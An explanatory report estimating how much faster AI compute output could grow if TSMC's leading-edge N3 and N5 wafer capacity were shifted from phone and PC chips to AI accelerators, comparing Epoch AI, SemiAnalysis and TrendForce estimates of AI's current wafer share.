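# Diverting leading-edge chip capacity from phones and PCs to AI: how much faster could AI compute grow?

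## What leading-edge capacity is, and how AI's share of it affects compute growth

Leading-edge chip capacity is the world's ability to make chips with the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume use. New phones, PCs and AI data centres all use processors made with these processes. Chipmakers can supply more AI chips by building new factories, which takes years, or more quickly by giving AI companies production that would otherwise have gone to phone and PC companies. Once nearly all the production goes to AI, only new factories and better chips can increase AI compute further.

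How much the second way could add to AI compute, and how fast, matters to anyone who wants to forecast or limit AI progress. The arithmetic is simple once the units are clear, and those come from how factories make chips.

### Wafers, dies and nodes

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines a chip as a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material. Factories build the same circuit pattern many times over a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. A phone processor is typically one die of around 100 square millimetres. An AI accelerator, a data-centre chip for training or running AI models, is much bigger. Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies, each close to 26 by 33 mm, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Factory capacity is measured in wafers per month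 or year because the number of chips a factory can make depends on their size.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology that determines how small the transistors are and how tightly they sit together. Names such as "3 nm" once referred to a real length on the chip but are now only labels. Each node is also a family of variants. Nvidia's "4N" belongs to the 5 nm family, N5, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts it there when it adds up wafers at "3–5 nm". That count leaves out the newest family, N2, which went into volume production at the end of 2025. Including N2 makes AI's share of the total look smaller, because phone chips moved to it first.

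| Node family | In volume since | Phone and PC chips | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (includes 4N, 4NP) | 2020 | Apple's iPhone and Mac processors of 2020 to 2022 | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell |
| N3 (includes N3E, N3P) | 2023 | Apple's later iPhone and Mac processors | Nvidia Rubin, Google TPU v7 and v8, Amazon Trainium3, AMD MI350X |
| N2 | late 2025 | Apple's newest processors, moving over from N3 | Later generations |

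Phone and PC chipmakers compete with AI chipmakers most directly for N3 capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that demand for N3 came at first mainly from phones and PCs. In 2026, almost every major accelerator family moved to N3 at the same time, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. This overlap may not continue at every node, since SemiAnalysis expects phones to skip A16, a successor to N2 whose design suits data-centre chips.

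All these names come from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts TSMC at about 90% of its market. N5, N3 and N2 together brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report of that quarter's earnings call. Samsung and Intel are the alternatives, but few large customers have moved to them because, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, it takes years to get a chip working on a new process, and the new process may turn out to be worse. TSMC's capacity is therefore a reasonable, if slightly low, estimate of the world's.

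### Why a new factory takes two to three years

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said on several earnings calls that building a factory takes two to three years, and SemiWiki quotes him as saying that ramping up production takes another one to two.

Much of the time goes on the machines and on getting them to work together. A wafer passes through thousands of steps. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that about 70 of a wafer's layers on N3 need lithography, the printing of a circuit pattern with light, and that about 20 of those need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and Patel puts its output at about 70 a year. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes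 it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on many planes, then rebuilds and tests it again on site. The whole process takes many months.

At TSMC's second factory in Arizona, the building was complete and tools were being installed in October 2026, but TSMC did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Some projects look faster. That month TSMC also announced an extra N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan, for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months away, although work on the site may have begun before the announcement. Introducing a new node takes far longer than adding a factory for an existing one. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a node, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

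A data centre, by contrast, takes less than a year to build, and Patel has seen Amazon finish one in eight months. So when demand for AI jumps, companies can build data centres to house the chips within a year, but not the factories to make them. Stratechery quotes Wei as saying that TSMC's 2026 budget of $52–56 billion would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, with most of its effect coming in 2028 and 2029.

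Earlier decisions therefore largely determine how many leading-edge wafers fabs can make over a year or two. TSMC can still get more wafers from its existing lines. It is also converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers, but this adds little to the total because N5 and N3 are both leading-edge. The large change possible in the short term is to reallocate wafers among customers.

### The growth identity

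The amount of AI computing power that the world's factories turn out in a year is a product of three quantities:

**yearly AI compute output = leading-edge wafers × AI share × compute per wafer**

The AI share is the fraction of leading-edge wafers that go into AI chips. Compute is usually a number of H100-equivalents: a chip with twice the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The equation is true by definition, provided that the wafers and the share refer to the same nodes and the same year. Because the quantities multiply, so do their growth rates:

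**growth in output = growth in wafers × growth in share × growth in compute per wafer**

Wafer production is the slow-growing factor. Dean assumed it would grow about 15% a year. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported from the October call that TSMC's capacity across all nodes, including old ones, has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. But most of the new capacity will be at advanced nodes, and TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Dean's 15% is a round number, and actual growth in any one year could be quite different. Output also depends on how much of their capacity factories use. Dean cited reports that N5 and N3 lines had sometimes run at as little as 70% of capacity, and filling idle lines adds output without new construction. With demand above supply in 2026, that small reserve has presumably gone.

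Compute per wafer grows because chip designs improve and newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Dean used a historical trend of 1.35× a year from the research group Epoch AI and checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected Rubin to deliver six times the raw performance of an H100 from about 2.4 times the silicon. That is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of silicon over three years, or 1.35× a year. The move from a 4 nm process to N3 accounts for a factor of 1.7 in that gain, so part of this growth depends on AI chips getting access to wafers made on newer nodes.

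Patel would probably consider 1.35× too low as a measure of useful work, because raw arithmetic speed leaves out the gains from faster links between chips and better memory. Patel estimates that Blackwell is around 20 times better than the earlier Hopper at serving one large model at a fixed speed, though both use the same process node. Based on arithmetic speed alone, we would expect a gain of two or three times. Blackwell uses about twice the silicon, so the gain per wafer is nearer ten times. This comparison covers only one workload, which suits the newer system, but it shows that the answer depends a good deal on how "compute" is defined.

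The remaining quantity, the AI share, behaves differently from the other two. Wafer output and compute per wafer have no fixed maximum, or at least none that binds soon. A share cannot pass 100%, and in practice it stops somewhere lower, since someone will go on paying for phones. Dividing the highest attainable share by the present one gives the reallocation headroom:

**reallocation headroom = maximum AI share ÷ present AI share**

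Headroom is the factor by which AI chip output could rise with no new factories, assuming that packaging and memory keep up. If AI has 12% of the wafers and could get 90%, the headroom is 7.5. Headroom is far more sensitive to the present share than to the maximum. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 80% only reduces it from 7.5 to 6.7, whereas a present share of 24% instead of 12% cuts it in half. At a present share of 60%, it is just 1.5. An error of a few percentage points in estimating today's share can therefore matter more than a larger error in estimating the maximum, which depends on how many phones the world will give up.

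The industry can also raise AI's share of leading-edge capacity from 12% to 90% only once, and each increase leaves less room for the next. Forecasts can implicitly include growth from a rising AI share. For example, Dean projected that AI chip production would grow 1.65× a year up to 2027 while capacity grew 1.15× a year, which requires AI's share to rise by about 1.43× a year. Dean expected production growth to slow to around 1.25× a year after 2027, when wafers would start to run short.

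### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose leading-edge capacity grows 1.15× a year, compute per wafer grows 1.35× a year, and AI chips' share of the wafers starts at 12% and can rise to at most 90%. The growth rates are Dean's, the 12% is close to what Epoch AI estimated for the four largest AI chip designers at 3–5 nm in 2025, and the 90% maximum is an assumption.

If AI's share stays at 12%, output grows by 1.15 × 1.35, or about 1.55× a year. If the share instead climbs to 90% over three years, it rises 7.5-fold, or 1.96× a year, and total growth becomes 1.55 × 1.96, or about 3× a year. In the fourth year the share can rise no further, so growth returns to 1.55×.

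| Year | AI share | Output if the share rises | Output at a constant 12% | Installed stock if the share rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 23% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 46% | 9.2 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 90% | 28 | 3.7 | 43 |
| 4 | 90% | 44 | 5.8 | 87 |
| 5 | 90% | 68 | 9.0 | 154 |

*All amounts are multiples of AI compute output in year 0.*

After the shift ends, output stays 7.5 times higher than it would have been at a constant share, but the extra growth stops. Extending the trend from the first three years would overestimate output by a factor of about two in year 4 and almost four in year 5.

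With new factories alone adding 15% a year, the same 7.5-fold increase would take more than 14 years. But diverting capacity to AI leaves fewer wafers for other products that need leading-edge chips. For every 100 wafers made in year 0, those products get 88. By year 3, total capacity has grown to 152 wafers, but other products get only 15.

The three-year length of the shift is also an assumption, and the growth rate depends heavily on it. If the whole shift happened in one year, output would grow nearly 12-fold that year. If it were spread over ten years, annual growth would rise only from 1.55× to 1.9×, which a forecaster could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

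### Yearly production and installed stock

The identity covers only production, meaning the chips that factories make in a year. AI companies train and run their models on the installed stock, which is all the working chips from this year and earlier years. People often quote one figure when they mean the other. The sales estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* measure production over a period, and adding up the periods gives a rough figure for the stock. Dean forecasts that factories will make 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, and that the stock will rise from 40 million to 100 million over 2027. More than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 would then be less than a year old.

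The stock responds to a change in production with a delay. The last column of the worked example assumes that output had been growing at 1.55× a year for a long time before year 0 and that nobody retires any chips. The second assumption is plausible over a few years, since Patel reports AI labs signing new rentals of two to three years for H100s that were already two years old. On these assumptions, the stock grows by at most 2.9× in a year, in year 3, even while production triples. The stock doubles again in year 4, after growth in production has fallen back to 1.55×, because so many chips are made that year compared with all earlier years. By the end of year 3, production is 7.5 times what it would have been at a constant share, but the stock is only about four times what it would have been, and about six times after two more years.

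## Estimates of the share AI chips already hold

In 2025, AI accelerators from the four largest designers took about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers. Forecasts for 2026 imply a share of roughly a quarter to just over a third, although packaging limits suggest that accelerators alone may take less. Some published figures are as high as 60% or 86%, but they cover only N3 and include other chips as well as accelerators.

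TSMC does not publish AI chips' share of its leading-edge capacity. It reports revenue by node and, separately, by type of product, but not how many wafers of each node each customer bought. High-performance computing, the product category closest to AI, brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*). That category also includes Apple's tablet and PC chips, so it is a poor guide to AI's share. Analysts instead have to estimate wafer numbers from sales, prices and chip sizes.

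### Epoch AI's count for 2025

Epoch estimates how many leading-edge wafers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon needed for their accelerators, and divides that by its estimate of how many leading-edge wafers factories sold in total.

Epoch AI estimates the wafer supply by dividing the revenue TSMC reports for each node by an estimated price per wafer, $20,000 for 3 nm (N3) and $17,500 for 5 nm (N5). In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3 (about 400,000 wafers) and $10.08 billion from N5 (about 576,000 wafers). The quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 1.28 million N3 wafers and 2.17 million N5 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so it scales the total up to about 3.83 million wafers.

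The demand side takes more steps. Companies report revenue for whole business segments, so Epoch divides that revenue by estimated selling prices to get the number of each chip sold. It then converts chips into wafers:

**wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

The number of chips per wafer depends on the size of the dies and how many go into each accelerator. Die yield is the fraction of dies that work. Packaging yield matters because a failure when the processor and memory are joined ruins the processor too. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and each accelerator needs two, as Blackwell does, so the wafer has enough dies for 30 accelerators. If 70% of the dies work and 95% of the packages survive, the wafer gives about 20 finished accelerators, and a million accelerators need about 50,000 wafers.

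Sales figures exclude chips that a company has built but not sold. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions in April of that year had left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a model for the Chinese market. Epoch adds both. To estimate the rest of Nvidia's stock, it takes the $21.4 billion of inventory on the company's January 2026 balance sheet, assumes that 70–80% of this relates to data-centre GPUs, and divides by what each chip costs to make.

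This does not work for Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. For its full dataset, Epoch extrapolates their shipments instead. Shipments of Amazon's Trainium2 grew about 17% a quarter during 2025, from 210,000 to 335,000, so Epoch projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, give or take 30%. Many of those chips would have used wafers from late 2025. Its equivalent estimate for Google's TPUs is 441,000, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. This uncertainty has only a small effect on the total, because Nvidia accounts for about three-quarters of the wafers that the four companies used.

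The last step accounts for the delay between making an accelerator's dies and selling the accelerator. In the short analysis that gives the 12% figure, Epoch AI assumes a delay of about 16 weeks, so it compares chips sold in 2025 with wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025. It estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers in those twelve months, so the four designers' 12% is about 0.4 million wafers.

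### Why Epoch also gives 10% and 11%

Based on Epoch's full dataset, AI chips' share in 2025 was about 10%. With a ceiling of 90%, this estimate would raise the reallocation headroom from 7.5x to 9x.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of twelve months. Production was growing fast, so calendar 2025 had more wafers than the year to August. Dividing 0.4 million AI wafers by 3.83 million gives 10.4%, while dividing by the midpoint of the earlier range gives 12%. Epoch's spending estimates support using about the same number of AI wafers in both cases. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on processor wafers in 2025, which would buy 370,000 to 400,000 wafers at $17,500 to $19,000 each.

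The full dataset assumes a delay of only ten weeks after the wafer is finished. This is probably the better assumption for a comparison with TSMC's revenue, which comes from finished wafers. But 12% is still a fair estimate for the chips that companies made in 2025, and neither figure is precise enough to make the two-point difference meaningful.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a third figure, about 11% for "2024 and 2025". This fits 2025 but not 2024, for which the full dataset has 7.1%. The lower figure matches Epoch's spending estimate for 2024, since $3.1 billion buys about 177,000 wafers at the N5 price, out of the 2.5 million in Epoch's quarterly counts. Older estimates were lower, at 3% for 2023 and about 5% for 2024.

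In the full dataset, the number of AI wafers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but AI's share rose only from 7.1% to about 10% because total sales of leading-edge wafers also grew by half. If AI's share had stayed at 7.1%, that growth would have given AI companies about 95,000 more wafers, a little under half of what they gained, and the rest came from their larger share.

### How far off the count could be

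Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, it randomly draws a value for every uncertain input, such as a wafer price or a yield, from a triangular distribution, in which probability peaks at the central estimate and falls in a straight line on either side. It then calculates the share that these values imply. The published figure is the median of the results, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

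Epoch's ranges for the supply inputs allow a rough check. It estimates that a 3 nm wafer sells for $17,000 to $22,000 and a 5 nm wafer for $16,000 to $19,000, and that TSMC has 85% to 95% of world capacity. If all three inputs are at the top of their ranges, the world made 3.3 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, and the 0.4 million AI wafers were 12% of them. If all three are at the bottom, the world made 4.6 million and the AI share was about 9%.

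The simulation draws each input independently, so it very rarely produces a case where every input is at the same end of its range. But the errors could be related. Epoch's wafer prices rest on outside estimates, and a source that underestimates N3 prices may well underestimate N5 prices too. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the simulated interval.

Die yield could matter more than any of this. Epoch puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies. In the illustration above, a million accelerators would need 41,000 wafers at a yield of 85% and 70,000 at 50%. Neither TSMC nor its customers publish the yield for a given chip.

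Outside estimates offer only a partial check on Epoch's figures. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million N3 wafers in 2025, 7% below Epoch's figure. Epoch suggests that the gap arises because it assumes one fixed price for the whole year, whereas actual prices vary by customer and by variant of the node. Epoch also says that its annual results agree with those of several banks and research firms, including JP Morgan, but the comparisons it publishes are for packaging and memory. Because Epoch uses the same chip counts throughout, these comparisons are good evidence that it has the number of accelerators about right, but they don't test its estimate of how many wafers each accelerator takes.

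Nearly all the known omissions make the estimated share too low. Epoch leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and several smaller designers, as well as the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data centres need. The short analysis also excludes any chips that Google and Amazon had in production but not yet in use. So 12% is closer to a minimum for AI's total use of leading-edge wafers than to a central estimate.

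The other 88% includes leading-edge chips for network equipment, ordinary servers and some cars, as well as phones and PCs. Some of the servers and network equipment are in AI data centres. Epoch's estimate does not separate these uses.

### Forecasts for N3 in 2026 and 2027

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's dataset ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. The best-known figures for 2026 are forecasts from that spring that cover only N3.

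In March, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The main reasons are Nvidia's move to N3 with Rubin, a large increase in Google's TPU production, and Amazon's Trainium3, which began production early in the year. SemiAnalysis based the estimates on its proprietary models of accelerator shipments and foundry output, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations, though they can repeat most of Epoch's.

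SemiAnalysis counts host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. Host processors are the general-purpose chips that feed work to the accelerators, such as the Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks. The networking chips are the switches that link GPUs within a rack, the larger switches that link racks, and the signal processors in optical cables. All of these are moving to N3 at about the same time as the accelerators. The Decoder described the 86% figure as the share going to AI accelerators, but it also covers these other chips.

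TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, appears to have a much lower estimate. Its *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that AI will take 36% of N3 capacity in 2026, and potentially more, up from 5% in 2025. The article comes from TrendForce's news service, which operates separately from its analysts. It took the figure second-hand from the outlet Next Apple, which had attributed it to TrendForce. The analysts' own release at the end of April, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), describes the same squeeze on N3 but gives no share for AI. The news article does not define what it counts as AI, and the only chips it names in connection with the figure are accelerators from Google and Amazon.

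The two forecasts appeared within three weeks of each other, so new information is unlikely to explain the difference. Different definitions could explain some of it. If TrendForce counts only accelerators and the firms otherwise agree, host processors and networking chips would make up the other 24 percentage points, which means they would need two-thirds as many N3 wafers as the accelerators. That seems high, because accelerators usually account for much more of the silicon in a rack than those other chips do. The firms probably also disagree about how many accelerators TSMC will make or how many wafers each one takes.

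In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more N3 capacity and that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production. Either forecast could be consistent with this later report.

It makes sense to count only accelerators when estimating how much AI compute a wafer provides, since accelerators do nearly all the computing. But an estimate of how many wafers are left to divert should also include host processors and network chips, because new accelerators are of little use without them. A forecaster can use either definition, as long as it is the same one for the share and for compute per wafer. Combining SemiAnalysis' broad share with a figure for compute per accelerator wafer would overestimate AI compute.

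### What a high share of N3 means for N3 and N5 together

N5 lines still made more wafers than N3 lines in 2025, so even a large share of N3 is a much smaller share of the two combined:

**combined share = (N3's part of all wafers × AI share of N3) + (N5's part × AI share of N5)**

By Epoch's quarterly counts, N3 made up 400,000 of TSMC's 976,000 leading-edge wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 41%. If AI had taken 60% of those N3 wafers, it would have used 240,000, or 25% of the leading-edge total. AI's share of the total would have been 15% if it had taken 36% of N3, and 35% if it had taken 86%.

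This does not include AI chips made on N5. Nobody seems to publish their share of N5 output, but the other estimates give a rough value for 2025. Epoch's figures imply a little under 0.4 million AI wafers. If 5% of N3 wafers went to AI, as TrendForce reportedly estimates, that accounts for about 64,000. The remaining 320,000 or so would be N5 wafers, about 15% of TSMC's N5 output.

If AI's share of N5 stays at 15%, N5 adds about nine percentage points to AI's combined share. TrendForce expects the world's N3 capacity to overtake its 5 and 4 nm capacity by the end of 2026, which would raise N3's weight in the combined share. The table uses N3 weights of 41% to 50% for 2026 and 50% for 2027.

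| Estimate | Year | Nodes | Chips counted as AI | Published share | Share of N3 and N5 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, full dataset | 2024 | N3 and N5 | Accelerators, four designers | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Epoch AI, full dataset | 2025 | N3 and N5 | Accelerators, four designers | about 10% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, short analysis | 2025 | N3 and N5 | Accelerators, four designers | about 12% | about 12% |
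| TrendForce, second-hand | 2025 | N3 | Not defined | 5% | Not calculated |
| TrendForce, second-hand | 2026 | N3 | Not defined | 36% | 24–26% |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | N3 | Accelerators, host processors, networking | just under 60% | 33–37% |
| SemiAnalysis | 2027 | N3 | Accelerators, host processors, networking | 86% | about 50% |

The 12% and 60% estimates differ mostly because they cover different years and nodes. AI chips' share did grow two- to threefold in a single year, but the estimates disagree by about ten percentage points on the size of that increase.

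The 15% AI share for N5 is the weakest input, and it could easily be too low for 2026. SemiAnalysis expects Blackwell, an N5 chip, to outsell Rubin that year, and the TrendForce article cites a report that Nvidia has moved some of its planned wafers towards Blackwell. If AI took 25% of N5 instead, the 2026 figures in the table would rise by five or six points. By 2027, 15% could be too high, as Blackwell production winds down.

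Packaging capacity is a reason to doubt the higher figures. TSMC's N3 lines could make around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026). The hardware site TweakTown reports an expected 180,000 by the fourth quarter. At full use, the lines would make about 1.9 million wafers over the year. AI would use about 0.7 million of these at TrendForce's estimated share and 1.1 million at SemiAnalysis's, compared with 0.4 million wafers on both nodes in 2025.

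But the year-end benchmarks that Epoch collected suggest that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins an accelerator's processor dies to its memory, grew only about 1.6-fold from 2025 to 2026. If accelerator wafers grew at the same rate, there would be about 0.6 million in 2026, or 15% of N3 and N5 combined. The difference could arise because other companies package some accelerators, yields may be lower on N3, and SemiAnalysis' total includes switches and other chips that do not all go through CoWoS. However, the combined effect would have to be large, and the true share for accelerators alone could well be below a quarter.

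TSMC's revenue is consistent with a wide range of estimates of AI's share of leading-edge capacity. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, estimates that AI accounted for about a third of revenue in mid-2026, when N5, N3 and N2 together brought in about two-thirds. Even if all the AI revenue came from leading-edge chips, AI would account for only about half of leading-edge revenue, and some AI revenue pays for packaging.

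The increase in AI chips' share since 2025 affects headroom much more than the choice between 10% and 12% does. With a ceiling of 90%, headroom is 3.6x at a share of 25% and 2.6x at a share of 35%. A forecast written in late 2026 that still starts from 12% would count many wafers that AI companies already have as available.

### The missing figure for N2

None of these estimates includes N2, and no one appears to have published AI's share of it. The closest estimate is from Kundojjala and colleagues, who expect Apple to take 48% of N2 and its successor A16 combined, the first time in a decade that Apple has not dominated a new node. Qualcomm and MediaTek also plan to make phone processors on N2, so the other 52% is not all AI.

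AI chips probably used only a small share of N2 capacity in 2026. AMD's MI400 uses N2 for its main computing dies, but most other accelerators were only just moving to N3 that year. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, expects more AI chips to move to the 2 nm family from 2027, including Amazon's Trainium4 and Google's eighth-generation TPU. SemiAnalysis says that TPU will stay on N3, so it is uncertain which accelerators will use N2.

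Leaving N2 out made little difference in mid-2026, when it brought in 3% of TSMC's revenue, but it will matter more as N2 production increases. TweakTown reports a target of 100,000 N2 wafers and 180,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch's count for late 2025 implies about 192,000 a month for N5. If all of these lines were full and none of the N2 wafers went to AI, a 35% AI share of N3 and N5 would be 28% of the three nodes together.

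N2 also affects how to interpret the 86% forecast for N3. SemiAnalysis attributes part of that increase to phone makers moving to N2 as they had already planned, although it thinks the shortage of N3 wafers is speeding up the move. For example, if N3 lines make 100 wafers, 60 for AI and 40 for phones, and phone makers move 25 of theirs to new N2 lines, AI companies could take the vacated capacity and raise their share of N3 from 60% to 85%. Phone makers would still have 40 wafers, and AI's share of the two nodes combined would rise only to 68%, because the new N2 lines add 25 wafers to the total.

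## How many AI chips the diverted wafers would make

Diverting a quarter of the N3 wafers that phones use in 2026 would provide enough silicon for about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. That is roughly 2 GW of AI compute, measured by the power the chips' data centres draw. At recent growth rates, the world's AI chip production rises by that much in about two months. Diverting all the phone N3 wafers would give about 8 GW. But AI companies can also take wafers from PC chips and other products, and N5 lines have more wafers left to divert than N3 lines.

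### What the phone wafers would make

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that phone chips would take 437,000 N3 wafers that year, or about 23% of the 1.9 million that TSMC's N3 lines could make at full capacity. AI would take just under 60%, leaving roughly 320,000 wafers, mostly for PC and server processors.

SemiAnalysis then calculated how many accelerators TSMC could make from 5% or 25% of the phone wafers, if it used them all for Nvidia's Rubin or all for Google's TPU v7. The last row of the table scales these results up to all the phone wafers. The gigawatt figures come from a separate estimate by Patel.

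| Phone N3 wafers diverted | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Power of the Rubin option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 GW |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 GW |
| 100% | 437,000 | 2.8 million | 6.0 million | 7.9 GW |

These are yearly amounts. If the wafers stayed with AI companies, they would get the same number of extra chips again the next year.

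The 25% scenario yields about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure for the 5% scenario looks too low by comparison only because a fifth of 0.7 million, or 0.14 million, is rounded down to 0.1 million.

The diverted wafers would provide similar computing power as TPU v7s or as Rubins, even though they would make about twice as many TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations it can do per second. Dean expected a Rubin to equal about six H100s. A 25% diversion would therefore provide about 3.5 million H100-equivalents as TPUs or 4.2 million as Rubins. The gap is too small to mean much, because Dean estimated the Rubin's performance before the chip existed.

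### Wafers per gigawatt

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, the 109,000 wafers diverted in the 25% scenario would be enough for about 2 GW.

This fits SemiAnalysis' chip count fairly well. If 0.7 million GPUs draw 2 GW, each one accounts for about 2.9 kW. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the AI chips inside it, which leaves about 1.4 kW for the GPU itself. That is somewhat more than the 1 kW that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives for a typical AI chip at full load. However, Patel runs SemiAnalysis, so both figures probably come from the same model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

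The size of the dies suggests that a wafer might make more GPUs than SemiAnalysis' figures imply. A wafer holds enough of the largest dies for about 30 two-die GPUs such as Rubin. If only half the dies work and 95% of the packages survive, the wafer still makes 14 GPUs, more than twice as many as those figures imply. The other N3 chips in a Rubin system probably explain part of the difference. Patel expects most of Nvidia's processors, switches and network chips to be on N3 by the end of 2026, and each new GPU needs some of these chips too. But to explain the whole difference, they would have to use more wafers than the GPUs do, which seems unlikely.

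Epoch AI's figures also suggest that a gigawatt takes fewer wafers. It estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, and its wafer counts for 2024 and 2025 total a little under 0.6 million. If the chips from those two years account for half of the 30 GW, they took about 38,000 wafers per gigawatt; if three-quarters, about 26,000. At those rates, a 25% diversion would give 3 to 4 GW, and all the phone wafers would give 11 to 17 GW.

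Epoch counts only the accelerators, though, and the chips it covers are older than Rubin. Patel's figure is probably closer to what a complete Rubin system needs, but the gap between the two figures is so large that the estimates of 2 GW and 8 GW are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Compared with total AI chip production

The comparison requires an estimate of annual AI chip production because nobody has a full count for 2026 yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from earlier in the year, put total sales so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will rise from 15 million to about 38 million in a year, an increase of about 23 million. Dean forecast 25 million for 2026.

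On these figures, diverting 25% of phone wafers would raise the year's AI compute production by 14–19%, equivalent to about two months of growth at 2.5× a year. Diverting all of them would raise production by 55–75%, or six to seven months of growth. Diverting 5% would raise it by 3–4%, which is less than the uncertainty in the production estimate.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. At about 800,000 a quarter, Broadcom would ship the 1.5 million TPUs in the 25% scenario in less than two quarters.

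TPUs are also the better example for 2026 because few Rubins were on sale for most of the year. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, according to Epoch. Wafers that TSMC diverted to Rubin late in 2026 would mostly become usable computing power in 2027.

The same diversion looks smaller when measured in gigawatts. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026, so 2 GW would be 10% of that and 8 GW would be 40%. Only 7% of the 30 GW for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 GW. But a gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with about half a million for the chips sold up to 2025, so a 25% diversion would add as much as 23–28% to the computing power of that stock. A forecast in gigawatts therefore can't be compared directly with one in H100-equivalents unless we know which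 chips the power is for.

The amounts are large for a single AI company on either measure. Patel says that OpenAI had roughly 2 GW at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. A quarter of one year's phone wafers could have made enough newer chips to use another 2 GW.

### Headroom at different starting shares

AI companies could take over capacity from other users as well as from phones on N3. Reallocation headroom, which includes all these users, is the highest share of capacity AI could reach divided by its present share. The table assumes a maximum share of 90% and shows how much faster AI chip output would grow if the whole shift took three years. Each year, the shift alone would multiply output by the cube root of the headroom.

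| Present AI share | What the share refers to | Headroom | Yearly growth from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | N3 and N5, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7.5× | 1.96× |
| 25% | N3 and N5, 2026 (from TrendForce's N3 share) | 3.6× | 1.53× |
| 35% | N3 and N5, 2026 (from SemiAnalysis' N3 share) | 2.6× | 1.37× |
| 36% | N3 only, 2026 (TrendForce) | 2.5× | 1.36× |
| 60% | N3 only, 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 1.5× | 1.14× |
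| 86% | N3 only, 2027 (SemiAnalysis) | 1.05× | 1.02× |

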